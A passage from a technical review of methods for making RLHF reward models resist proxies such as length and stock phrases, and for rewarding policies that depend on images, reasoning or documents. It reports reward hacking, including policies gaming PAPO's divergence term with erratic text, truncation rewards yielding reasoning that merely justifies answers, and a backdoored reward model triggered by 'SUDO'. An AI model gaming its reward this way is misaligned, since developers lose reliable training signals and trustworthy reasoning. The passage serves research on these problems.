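Let $e_t$ be the embedding of token $t$ in the prompt or in either response, and let $m_t$ be 1 if someone has marked that token as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$L(\theta)=L_{\mathrm{BT}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t m_t\,\Big\|\nabla_{e_t}\big[r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big\|^2$$

A token in a response affects only that response's score, so the penalty limits how sensitive the score is to it. A token in the prompt affects both scores, and its gradients for the two scores are subtracted, so the penalty doesn't apply to effects that raise both scores equally. This is right because those effects don't change which response scores higher.

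A model can lower this penalty, like other gradient penalties, by shrinking all its scores. The Bradley-Terry loss partly counteracts this because it falls as the preferred response's score rises further above the rejected one's.

A penalty that needs a mask, like this one, could work for a stock opening phrase but not for length or flattery, which are properties of the whole response. It doesn't work for confidence either, because a mask can mark a word like "definitely" but can't mark missing hedges, which can also make an answer sound confident.

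No published work appears to have trained a reward model with this loss, so it is unknown how well the masked penalty would work on preference data. The closest methods use gradients for other purposes. Ackermann and colleagues penalise gradients with respect to the policy's weights. *Grad2Reward* (2026) takes the gradient of a judge model's decision with respect to each token's embedding and uses it to divide the reward among the tokens of a response. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses embedding gradients to find the words whose paraphrase is most likely to fool a reward model.

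### An information bottleneck

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, restrict how much the score can depend on, without naming any feature. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses the prompt and response into a short list of numbers $s$, and a small network computes the score $g(s)$ from that list alone. Each entry of $s$ is random, with a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$ that the language model chooses for each input. Training minimises

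$$-\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big)+\lambda\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The second term penalizes information. For one entry it equals $\frac12(\mu^2+\tau^2-1-\log\tau^2)$, which is zero when the entry is pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For an entry with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the penalty is about 0.82. The model should therefore encode a feature only if it helps predict which response wins by enough to offset the penalty.

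The labellers' choices therefore determine what counts as irrelevant, which is a serious weakness in a guard against proxies. If the longer response wins 75% of comparisons, length is relevant by this definition, and it takes little information to represent, since a single entry can encode it. Correctness probably takes more, so a tight bottleneck could keep length and discard part of the evidence of correctness. When length is partly informative, the loss does not separate the part that reflects content from the part that reflects padding.

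The bottleneck also limits information only on average over the training data. A policy can later produce responses whose representations lie far outside the usual range. Miao and colleagues found that this happens when a policy hacks: responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were outliers in $s$, and the same pattern did not appear in an ordinary reward model. They therefore add a penalty during policy training:

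$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)-\gamma\sqrt{(s-\bar s)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\bar s)}\Big]$$

Here $\bar s$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $s$ over the starting model's responses. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response is from the average relative to the normal spread in that direction. Miao and colleagues prove that the penalty amounts to a form of pessimism. Like other forms, it can't help with faults the starting model already has. If that model pads its answers, for example, the penalty treats padding as normal. It also penalizes responses that are unusual because they are better.

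GPT-4 compared the resulting policies. With Llama 2, the policy trained on InfoRM won 58.5% of helpfulness comparisons against one trained on an ordinary reward model and lost 13.9%. A policy trained on an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty is a weak baseline, though. With Qwen 2.5 and a KL penalty on the baseline policy, InfoRM alone won 29.7% of harmlessness comparisons and lost 37.8%. With the latent penalty added, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%. InfoRM clearly won on helpfulness with or without the latent penalty. The bottleneck doesn't seem to be a full substitute for limiting the policy.

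### Separating causal from non-causal factors

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extend the bottleneck by giving unwanted information somewhere to go. Their model, CausalRM, splits the representation $h$ of a prompt and response into two lists, $z_c$ with 128 entries for "causal" factors and $z_n$ with 512 for the rest. Only $z_c$ feeds the score. The full objective is

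$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\omega}\;L_{\mathrm{BT}}+\lambda_1 K_c+\lambda_2 K_n+\lambda_3\|h-\hat h(z_c,z_n)\|^2-\lambda_4 L_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

$K_c$ and $K_n$ are bottleneck penalties like InfoRM's, one for each list. The next term requires the two lists together to reconstruct $h$, so the model can't simply discard information. $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of an adversary, a second scoring network with weights $\omega$ that predicts the winner from $z_n$. The adversary is trained to lower this loss, while the rest of the model is trained to raise it by removing the information the adversary uses from $z_n$.

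Despite the names "causal" and "non-causal", the objective doesn't guarantee that the score depends only on causal features. The adversary removes predictive information from $z_n$, which the score never uses, but it doesn't remove proxies from $z_c$. If length predicts the labels, the adversary pushes length out of $z_n$, and the reconstruction term then favours encoding it in $z_c$. Only the penalty $K_c$ counteracts this. As with InfoRM, the labellers' choices determine what is relevant, and a partly informative feature stays in the score as long as it predicts those choices well enough.

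In practice CausalRM did better than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in training, then to 30% of each in testing. They call this a test of sycophancy, although the phrase contains no flattery. The table shows accuracy at picking the preferred response in this test, the change relative to clean data, and the results of a separate experiment training policies on mathematics.

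| Reward model | Accuracy with stock phrase | Change from clean data | Policy's accuracy, GSM8K and MATH | Policy's accuracy, five other maths sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | −11.4 | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 62.2% | −8.9 | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 | 74.0% | 89.6% |

GoalRM, a competing method, trains the representation by contrasting preferred and rejected responses. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 66.9% and 80.0% on the two groups of mathematics problems.

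Both bottleneck methods resisted relying on the phrase, even though it predicted the labels and took little information to represent. Without the adversary, CausalRM's accuracy in this test fell from 70.6% to 67.3%, so the adversary helps, possibly as a regulariser. Removing both bottleneck penalties lowered accuracy to 46.0%, which is worse than guessing. The comparison with a single undivided list is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues report the same figures for it as for InfoRM, which they ran with a bottleneck weight of 0.1, while CausalRM's was 0.001, so the split may not be the only difference.

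Yang and colleagues traced InfoRM's collapse on mathematics, shown in the table, to the policy's responses, many of which stopped early or left out the box that should contain the final answer. A bottleneck could cause this. If nearly every solution in the training data had a boxed answer, the box didn't help predict which solution won, so the reward model could have discarded information about it even though the box is essential. But Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor's method with its recommended settings, and their description doesn't mention the latent penalty, which might have flagged these responses as outliers.

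They also report that CausalRM's score hardly varies with length. Across groups of solutions sorted by length, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the single list and 0.12 for ODIN, a method that gives length a separate scoring head. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test compares solutions to different problems, and the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the overall level of scores for each problem arbitrary. Lengthening a solution to the same problem would have tested reliance on length directly.

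### Correcting scores with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers use it because single features are often easier to interpret than the hidden state. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses one to find and weaken features that make a reward model change its preference when the meaning of the responses hasn't changed.

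The researchers took pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and altered them until it ranked them wrongly. They paraphrased the responses, or appended a warning to the better one ("This response may be harmful or misleading") and a reassurance to the worse one. For one deliberately poisoned reward model, they inserted its trigger word, "SUDO". A small classifier could tell paraphrased pairs from original ones with 94.6% accuracy using the sparse features of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, but only 50.9% using the raw hidden state.

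They tried two corrections that leave the reward model's own weights alone. Steering picks the features whose activation rises most after the alterations and suppresses them. Residual correction instead learns an adjustment $c$ to the score, a weighted sum of all the sparse features. Writing $\Delta$ for the better response's value minus the worse one's, it minimises

$$\sum_{\text{altered}}\max\big(0,\;m-\Delta r-\Delta c\big)+\lambda\sum_{\text{original}}\big(c_w^2+c_l^2\big)$$

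The first term penalizes altered pairs that are not ranked correctly by a margin $m$, and the second keeps the adjustment near zero on original pairs.

On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, residual correction restored the right ranking for 81–100% of pairs with appended phrases, depending on the reward model. For paraphrases, it restored only 20.5% with the Skywork Llama model and 33.3% with a Qwen model, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. Steering did slightly better on these paraphrases, but lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, from 83.0% to 59.6%. Neither correction has been tested in policy training, which would push the policy to exploit whatever the correction had missed.

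Whoever writes the alterations decides what is irrelevant. This is more explicit than relying on the labels, but it covers only the alterations someone thought of. It also requires a judgment about meaning, which can be wrong. For example, a reader who sees the appended warning that an answer may be misleading has some reason to prefer another one, so training the reward model to ignore the warning may remove useful information.

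In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start with a policy that has already learned to hack. They train a new reward network to distinguish the policy's responses from those of the model before preference training, which gives an estimate of the reward the policy learned to pursue. A sparse autoencoder then splits this estimated reward into a sum of feature contributions. They flag each feature whose contribution on known examples of hacking is more than two standard deviations above its usual level, remove the flagged features from the reward, and retrain the policy on what remains. They report less hacking, with capabilities within 3% of the original model's. Removing a feature also removes anything legitimate it contributed, and the method does not remove hacks that nobody has collected examples of.

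### Subtracting a measured bias

For length there is a simpler option, which is to measure how the score varies with it and subtract the difference. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that the score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length $\ell$. They fit a smooth curve $\hat b(\ell)$ to the scores of many responses and use

$$\hat r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\hat b(\ell(y))$$

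The reward model needs no retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

The method assumes that long answers are on average no better than short ones. Suppose instead that each extra hundred words adds 0.5 to true quality, because longer answers cover more, and that the reward model adds an undeserved 0.3 on top. The fitted curve then rises by 0.8 per hundred words, and subtracting it removes both parts. If two answers differ only in that one is a hundred words longer, the true gap between them is 0.5, the original scores give a gap of 0.8, and the corrected scores give 0. The correction has replaced an overestimate of 0.3 with an underestimate of 0.5.

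Huang and colleagues reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02 across 33 reward models. The correction, combined with a small fixed penalty on length, raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.1 points on average and lowered it by about one point at worst. When they used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO, win rates rose by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 and 7 for Gemma 2. Those win rates come from a version of AlpacaEval that also adjusts for length, so the test and the method rely on similar assumptions about how much length should count. The policies also lost less accuracy on eight ordinary benchmarks than policies trained on the original scores, which is more independent evidence of improvement.

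Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, subtract a direction inside the model instead of a curve. They collect pairs that differ in one property, such as a correct solution and a wordier version of it, and average the difference in the last hidden state. This gives a direction $p$ of length 1. They then remove that component from every hidden state $h$:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

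If the score is a linear function of the hidden state, $r=w^\top h$, the new score is $r-\alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. The method therefore also subtracts a measured bias, but it measures that bias from the model's own representation, so it can handle properties that a program can't count, such as hedging.

Removing the length direction also reduced the bias whether a reward model favoured or penalised length. An older model preferred wordy solutions, as expected, but several recent ones penalised them so heavily that they chose short wrong answers over long correct ones. Fein and colleagues suspect that training against length bias had overcorrected. A fixed length penalty would make these recent models worse.

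In best-of-64 selection, the method lowered the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. It did better than Huang's correction, probably because Huang and colleagues fit one curve to all prompts, so the curve also reflects differences between prompts that call for long answers and those that call for short ones. On grade-school mathematics, the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

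In the most informative experiment, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether a reward model preferred higher confidence on the questions it could answer correctly. The table gives the correlation after removing the directions for confidence at different strengths.

| Reward model | Unchanged | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
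| AllenAI Llama, 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the Qwen model but removed most of it for the two Llama models, because their response to stated confidence was already partly justified. This can happen when a feature is partly informative. The right strength of removal differs from model to model, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

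Agreement with the user was even harder to correct. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models preferred it 24–63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right. A single direction apparently represents agreement in both cases, and only the facts of the question distinguish the two.

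In both methods, the developer decides what is irrelevant by choosing what to measure. Both are also almost guaranteed to look good on the data used to fit them, which is why *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) re-examines such corrections under optimisation.

### Changing the data instead

The main alternative to all of these methods is to change the training comparisons. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds responses taken from other prompts. A response written for the prompt is always preferred to one written for another prompt, and two responses from other prompts count as a tie. A long, well-formatted answer to the wrong question loses, so format alone can't decide the winner. DPO policies trained with the resulting reward model won 52.5% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval, up from 33.5% with an ordinary reward model.

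Liu and colleagues claim to prove that this removes the influence of any artifact that doesn't depend on the prompt. Their proof doesn't rule out a reward model that gives a large bonus for being on topic and credits length only among on-topic responses. Such a model would satisfy every added comparison and still prefer the longer of two relevant answers, which is the choice that matters when training a policy. Tie training avoids this by using two good answers to the same prompt, but someone has to find those answers. Liu and colleagues' method labels the added comparisons by a rule, without anyone having to judge whether length is informative.

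In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reward use of the prompt more directly. They train a decoder to reconstruct a prompt's embedding from a response, and adjust the Bradley-Terry loss so that responses with a lower reconstruction error get higher scores. This raised a 9-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. But a harmful request is hard to reconstruct from a refusal, so they had to switch the adjustment off when the preferred response looked much further off topic than the rejected one. A response that merely restates the question might also have a low reconstruction error.

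### Compared with attribution penalties

The strongest argument for these methods is that they can act on properties of the whole response. Some also act at every input, whereas a gradient penalty acts only at the training examples. Once Fein and colleagues fully remove a direction from the hidden state, changes along it, however large, have no effect on a linear score, so there is no equivalent of the cubic decoy. Most of the methods also need less compute than a gradient penalty because they don't differentiate a gradient.

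But the guarantee applies to a direction or a list of numbers inside the model, not to the property the developer has in mind. Fein and colleagues note that some reward models store the same bias along several directions, so removing one leaves the others. A token mask is cruder but easier to check, because it specifies which words should not matter. Anyone can test this by changing those words and scoring the response again. Calling a factor "causal" does not specify which words should not matter in any particular text.

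Nobody knows which approach is better for proxies that do have a location. The stock phrase that Yang and colleagues added to their data would make a fair test, because a mask could mark it exactly, but they did not include a gradient penalty in their comparison.

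## Rewarding a policy for depending on its evidence

Even with an unbiased reward model, a policy can answer from memory or from the wording of the question and ignore the document or image in its prompt. A dependence reward gives the policy a higher score when its output changes after the training algorithm removes or corrupts that evidence.

Removing the evidence directly tests whether a policy relies on it, but not whether the policy uses it correctly. Suppose a picture shows either a circle or a square, and the policy has to name the shape. One policy always gets it right, while another calls every circle a square and every square a circle. Without the picture, both have to guess. Their outputs change by the same amount, so a dependence reward gives them the same reward. Some other part of the training signal has to distinguish them.

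### Contrasting two images

In the experiment that motivated *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, on 10,000 comparisons between answers about images. They then repeated the training with every image removed from the comparisons. The version trained without images did about as well as the first, or slightly better, on MMHalBench, where GPT-4 checks answers about images for invented details.

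The DPO loss allows this, just as the Bradley-Terry loss allows a reward model to ignore the question. If the wording of the rejected responses is usually enough to identify them, the policy can learn the preferences from the text. The result means that Bunny learned almost nothing from the images in the DPO training data. It may still have used images during the test, since it was given them there.

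Their method, mDPO, adds a comparison in which the response stays the same and the image changes:

$$L_{\mathrm{image}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid m_w,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid m_l,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the question, $m_w$ is the original image, and $m_l$ is a random crop that lacks some of the information the answer needs. If training changes the response's log-probability by the same amount for both images, the change cancels. The policy can lower this loss only by treating the two images differently.

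The policy can do that by making the good response more likely with the original image or less likely with the crop. The second way teaches it nothing about the original, so another term rewards the policy for raising the good response's probability above its starting value, given the original image.

The table compares results for Bunny and LLaVA, a model with 7 billion parameters. AMBER, a second test, checks image descriptions against a list of the objects in each image.

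| Training | Hallucination rate, MMHalBench | Descriptions with hallucinations, AMBER | Objects covered, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, before | 58% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny, DPO | 56% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny, mDPO | 42% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA, before | 57% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA, DPO | 65% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA, mDPO | 54% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Most of Bunny's gain came from the image comparison. Without it, the hallucination rate on MMHalBench was 53%, and without the further term it was 48%. The choice of the worse image also mattered. When the worse image was a crop, 27.0% of responses on a third test mentioned an object that wasn't there, compared with 40.7% when it was an unrelated picture and 44.3% with DPO. A policy can recognise an unrelated picture from its general subject, without learning to check any details.

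The drop in object coverage is a concern because a policy that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. The share of mentioned objects that were absent also fell, from 7.6% to 4.6% on the third test. Mentioning fewer objects wouldn't by itself lower that share, but naming only the most obvious ones would. Questions with a false premise about the image are better evidence, because to do well on them a model has to notice that the image contradicts the text. Bunny's score on these questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17 out of 6, which accounts for about half of its overall gain over DPO on MMHalBench.

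### Paying for divergence

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They first examined 200 wrong answers from a Qwen2.5-VL model trained with GRPO and traced 67% of them to misreading the image, such as matching a label to the wrong side of a triangle. Like the attention rewards, their method, PAPO, relies on questions with known answers.

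After the policy has written a response, PAPO blackens a random 60% of the image and recalculates the probability of every token in that same response. The objective, which training maximises, is

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}+\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,I)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,I_{\mathrm{mask}})\big)-\eta_1 H(\pi)-\eta_2 H(\pi_{\mathrm{mask}})$$

where $I$ is the image and $\pi_{\mathrm{mask}}$ is the same policy looking at the blackened version. The entropy $H$ measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Unlike the usual KL cost, this divergence is a payment for moving away from what the policy would have written without most of the image.

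The table gives average accuracy across the benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that has no KL cost.

| Method and model size | Without PAPO | With PAPO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 47.9% | 49.9% | 4.4% |
| GRPO, 7B | 58.8% | 61.7% | 4.4% |
| DAPO, 3B | 52.4% | 55.2% | 5.5% |
| DAPO, 7B | 55.0% | 63.2% | 17.5% |

The 17.5% gain is misleading because training with DAPO alone had collapsed at that size. Adding only an entropy penalty to DAPO raised its average to 62.3%, so only about one point of the eight-point gain can be attributed to the dependence reward. The random-cue experiments showed that this kind of control is necessary.

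The gain for the 7B model with GRPO is also narrow. About 60% of it came from one object-counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%, while several of the other scores hardly moved. A dependence reward should help most with counting, because counting clearly requires the image.

Perception errors fell by 30.5%. Wang, Guo and colleagues also followed up 60 questions that the GRPO model had got wrong by misreading the image. With PAPO, 41% of the answers became correct, 24% were still wrong because of a misreading, and 25% contained a different kind of mistake.

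### How policies gamed the divergence

The results were sensitive to the weight $\gamma$. For the 3B model trained with GRPO, average accuracy was 47.9% without the term, rose to 49.9% as the weight increased to 0.02, and fell to 34.4% at 0.04.

A collapsed policy often began its response sensibly, then drifted into unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1 mini rated the responses of a collapsed 7B model about 18% lower for relevance than those of an ordinary GRPO model. As the policy collapsed, its entropy rose whether it was given the full image or the blackened one, and its reward for correct answers fell.

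If the divergence term is unbounded, the policy can gain more reward by increasing it than by answering correctly. The reward for a correct answer is fixed at 1, but the policy can always increase the divergence by making its response even less likely without the image. When all five responses in a GRPO group are right, or all five are wrong, the correctness reward gives no training signal, but the divergence term still affects the update.

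The way PAPO estimates the divergence makes the problem worse. For a sampled token whose probability is $\rho$ times as high with the full image as with the blackened one, the paper gives the estimate

$$\rho-\log\rho-1$$

This is 0 when $\rho=1$, 6.7 when $\rho=10$ and 94.4 when $\rho=100$. It is also positive when the image makes a token *less* likely, such as 3.6 when $\rho=0.01$. The formula rewards any difference between the two probabilities, whether or not the token describes the picture.

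Improbable tokens tend to have erratic ratios, so a policy can probably raise the estimate by writing improbable text. That would explain the rising entropy, and it fits the finding that the divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token in the collapsed model as in the ordinary one. Wang, Guo and colleagues likewise conclude that the model had learned to exploit the term with unpredictable text.

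The larger model was more prone to collapse. A weight of 0.02 worked best for the 3B model but made the 7B model collapse. The paper doesn't establish why. A larger model may find odd, high-scoring text in fewer training steps, or its sharper predictions may produce more extreme ratios. Two sizes from one model family are weak evidence of a trend, but the result is worrying because developers would want to use the method on much larger models. Blackening the whole image also brought on the collapse sooner.

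Penalising entropy with both versions of the image kept the 7B model from collapsing at a weight of 0.02 and gave the best average, 61.7%. Penalising entropy only with the full image gave 61.1%, and a stronger KL penalty for moving away from the starting model gave 60.4%. Penalising entropy only with the blackened image delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

These repairs block the route through improbable text, but the incentive to increase the divergence remains, and training still failed at a weight of 0.04 despite the entropy penalty. A collapse can also be easy to miss. When the penalty's coefficient was 0.01 instead of 0.05, the 7B model collapsed late in training, yet its average score was 59.4%, slightly above ordinary GRPO's 58.8%. Its counting score had risen to 92.5%, which offset losses of about three points on two mathematics benchmarks.

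### Limiting what dependence can earn

Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *CPPO*, replace the unbounded payment with one that levels off. Their method compares the original image with two altered versions. One loses most of its content through masking or cropping, and the other has a harmless change, such as a slight rotation or a shift in colour. Let $b$ be the divergence between the policy's predictions for the original and the damaged image, and $a$ the divergence for the harmless change. The loss for a token is

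$$\log\!\big(1+e^{(a-b)/\tau}\big)$$

where $\tau$ sets the scale. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, with $b-a$ as the gap. If $\tau=1$, widening the gap from 0 to 5 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.007. Widening it from 5 to 50 gains almost nothing, whereas a plain KL term would go on paying for every unit. The harmless version also discourages the policy from writing text that changes with every pixel.

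CPPO applies this loss only in responses with an above-average reward, and only to the half of the tokens whose entropy rises most when the image's content is removed. PAPO also rewards dependence in wrong answers, which can reinforce a misreading. Rewarding dependence only in successful responses ties it to correct use of the image, though imperfectly, since a correct answer can still contain a misread detail that didn't affect the result.

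Both methods used the same training data in this comparison, which gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | PAPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 37.8% | 38.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 46.7% | 46.8% | 48.2% |

PAPO's advantage over GRPO almost disappears here, probably in part because these seven benchmarks don't include the counting test. CPPO's gain is small, but its extra computation doesn't fully explain it. CPPO took 39% longer to train than GRPO, but GRPO still scored a point lower when its training time was doubled, on the four benchmarks that Rezaei and colleagues checked. CPPO also seems more stable. In a smaller experiment on geometry problems, it scored 35.2% with a weight of 0.04, below the 38.6% it reached with the best weight but above GRPO's 34.7%.

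Another option is to pay nothing for dependence and use it only to decide which tokens get the credit for an answer. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, measure how much each token's prediction changes without the image and convert this to a weight $\omega_t$. If a response has $T$ tokens and an advantage $A$ (its reward relative to the group), each token receives

$$A_t=A\,\omega_t,\qquad \sum_t\omega_t=T$$

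The weights always have the same total, so a response can't get more reward by depending more on the image. When an answer is wrong, the tokens that depended most on the image get most of the penalty, which is sensible if most errors come from misreading the image.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had taken an intermediate approach, VPPO, in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*. VPPO updates only the tokens that depend most on the image, but it also gives more weight to responses that depend more on the image overall. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, a 7B model averaged 52.7% with DAPO, 53.6% with PAPO, 54.1% with VPPO and 54.7% with the fixed-total method. The fixed-total method also trained stably without an entropy penalty. These differences are small, but they suggest that a dependence measure can help without being optimized directly.

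Dependence on the evidence carries some information about truth. Ye and colleagues found that words in image captions depended on the image more, on average, when they named objects in the picture than when they named invented objects. This supports using dependence to divide credit, though an average difference doesn't show that any particular image-dependent word is correct.

### Written reasoning as evidence

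Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can serve as evidence too. Developers want the answer to depend on the reasoning because it may improve accuracy and people read it to monitor the model. A policy rewarded only for correct answers could reach an answer by a shortcut and then write steps that merely justify it.

Rewarding a policy when cutting its reasoning short changes its answer, or makes that answer less likely, can favor vague reasoning over careful reasoning. Careful reasoning often reaches an answer and then checks it, so cutting out the check leaves the answer intact and the policy gets little reward. Vague reasoning that never derives the answer can get more, because the model has to guess without the missing part.

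Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *CRoS* that policies moved in this direction. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. Two of their training rewards, early answering and CIR, depended on cutting the reasoning. Both applied only to correct responses, on top of the reward for correctness.

Their alternative, CRoS, shuffles the reasoning steps but keeps the content of each one. If $s$ is the original reasoning and $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_M$ are shuffled versions, the score is

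$$F=\ell(s)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde s_j)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the policy's final answer. A high score means that shuffling the steps makes the answer less likely. The method ranks the correct responses to each question by this score and adds a bonus or deduction according to rank, so an extreme score earns no more than first place.

| Reward added to correctness | Accuracy, new puzzles | Informative steps | Average length in tokens | Admits influence of a hint |
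|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 52% | 1,890 | 18.8% |
| Early answering | 34.2% | 41% | 350 | 4.8% |
| CIR | 34.2% | 31% | 316 | 10.7% |
| CRoS | 46.8% | 54% | 1,762 | 34.0% |

The reasoning explicitly derived the answer in only 27% and 30% of cases with the two truncation rewards, compared with 74% with CRoS. Yet on the kinds of puzzle used in training, the models trained with truncation rewards were within two points of the accuracy of a model trained for correctness alone, so a developer who tested only on those puzzles would have missed most of the damage.

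Another method rewards a policy when inserting an error into its reasoning changes its answer, so a policy that notices and corrects errors gets less reward. Accuracy on new puzzles was 43.0%, but signs of self-correction fell from 18% of responses to 12%. On one arithmetic puzzle, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

The harm from truncation is clearer than the benefit from shuffling. The main test had 500 problems, so CRoS's 5-point lead over correctness alone amounts to 25 problems. In a second evaluation, which drew many responses to each problem, the average response was correct 45.8% of the time with CRoS, 44.2% with correctness alone, and again about 34% with the truncation rewards.

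Yu and colleagues argue that CRoS responds less to the content of the reasoning than the older measures do. When they inserted a sentence that revealed the answer, the CRoS score ranged from 0.07 to 0.12 depending on the sentence's position, while the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68. However, CRoS scores are smaller overall, and in proportion to their size they varied slightly more than the error-insertion score, which ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. CRoS uses a frozen copy of the starting model to calculate $\ell$. This makes CRoS harder to manipulate, but it also means that CRoS measures how much the starting model depends on the order of the steps, not how much the trained policy does.

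The last column of the table comes from a test with planted hints, such as a claim that a professor had given a particular answer. CRoS made the policy more likely to acknowledge when a hint had changed its answer. But it also raised the policy's sycophancy score to 0.218, compared with 0.139 when training for correctness alone and 0.106 before training. On a set of unanswerable questions, the policy trained with CRoS declined to answer only 4.0% of the time, compared with 7.6% for correctness alone.

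The researchers suggest that when a policy relies more on its reasoning, more of the reasoning's content will end up in its answer, including bad hints and attempts to answer questions it should decline. Disclosing a hint's influence helps a person monitor the model, but the answer can still be wrong.

### Following a supplied document

A supplied document can itself be false. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow a document even when it contradicts what they learned in training. They had a language model write passages about true facts, then made the passages false by replacing names. One passage, for example, described the English footballer Bobby Moore as American. In each DPO comparison, the preferred response followed the passage and the rejected response gave the true answer.

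On questions about a single fact, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2 7B and from 35.8% to 69.7% for Llama 3 8B. Training on the preferred responses alone barely changed these figures, so the contrast with the rejected response mattered. The models' own knowledge seemed largely intact, since their scores without documents on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by at most about two points.

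That test doesn't show whether the models can still recognise a false document, and the training discourages them from doing so, because the false answer is the preferred one in every comparison. Before any such training, GPT-4o followed the altered passages only 12.1% of the time, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Rejecting a passage is a failure if the passage is a company's current price list, but it may be good judgment if the passage comes from an unreliable website.

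Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, instead reward the policy for how much its own response depends on a document. Each training prompt contains a set of documents $D$, with labels that identify the supporting ones, $D^+$. The dependence of a response $y$ is the drop in its log-probability when the most important supporting document is missing:

$$\mathcal E(y)=\log P(y\mid x,D)-\min_{d\in D^+}\log P(y\mid x,D\setminus\{d\})$$

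This is a sum over tokens, so longer responses can get a higher reward. With no correction for length, the policy soon wrote repetitive answers of the maximum length. Dividing by the number of tokens $T$ slowed learning, so the researchers divided by $\sqrt T$ and ignored scores below a threshold. Under this rule, doubling the length still raises the reward by 41% if the new text depends on the document as much as the old. Repetition raises it less, because a fact already in the response is easier to predict without the document.

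Rewarding dependence alone can still produce what Tan and colleagues call "faithfully wrong" answers, which take something from a document accurately but get the question wrong. Their final reward multiplies dependence, rescaled to between 0 and 1 within each group of responses, by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing. A correct answer can also earn nothing if it has the least dependence in its group, so the policy has little reason to answer correctly from memory.

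Across seven question-answering benchmarks, Qwen3 8B averaged 83.6% when trained for correctness, 83.9% for correctness and citations, 83.8% for dependence alone and 85.0% for the product. Dependence alone did as well as correctness. The labels identify which documents support the right answer, so learning to depend on those documents also helps the model answer correctly.

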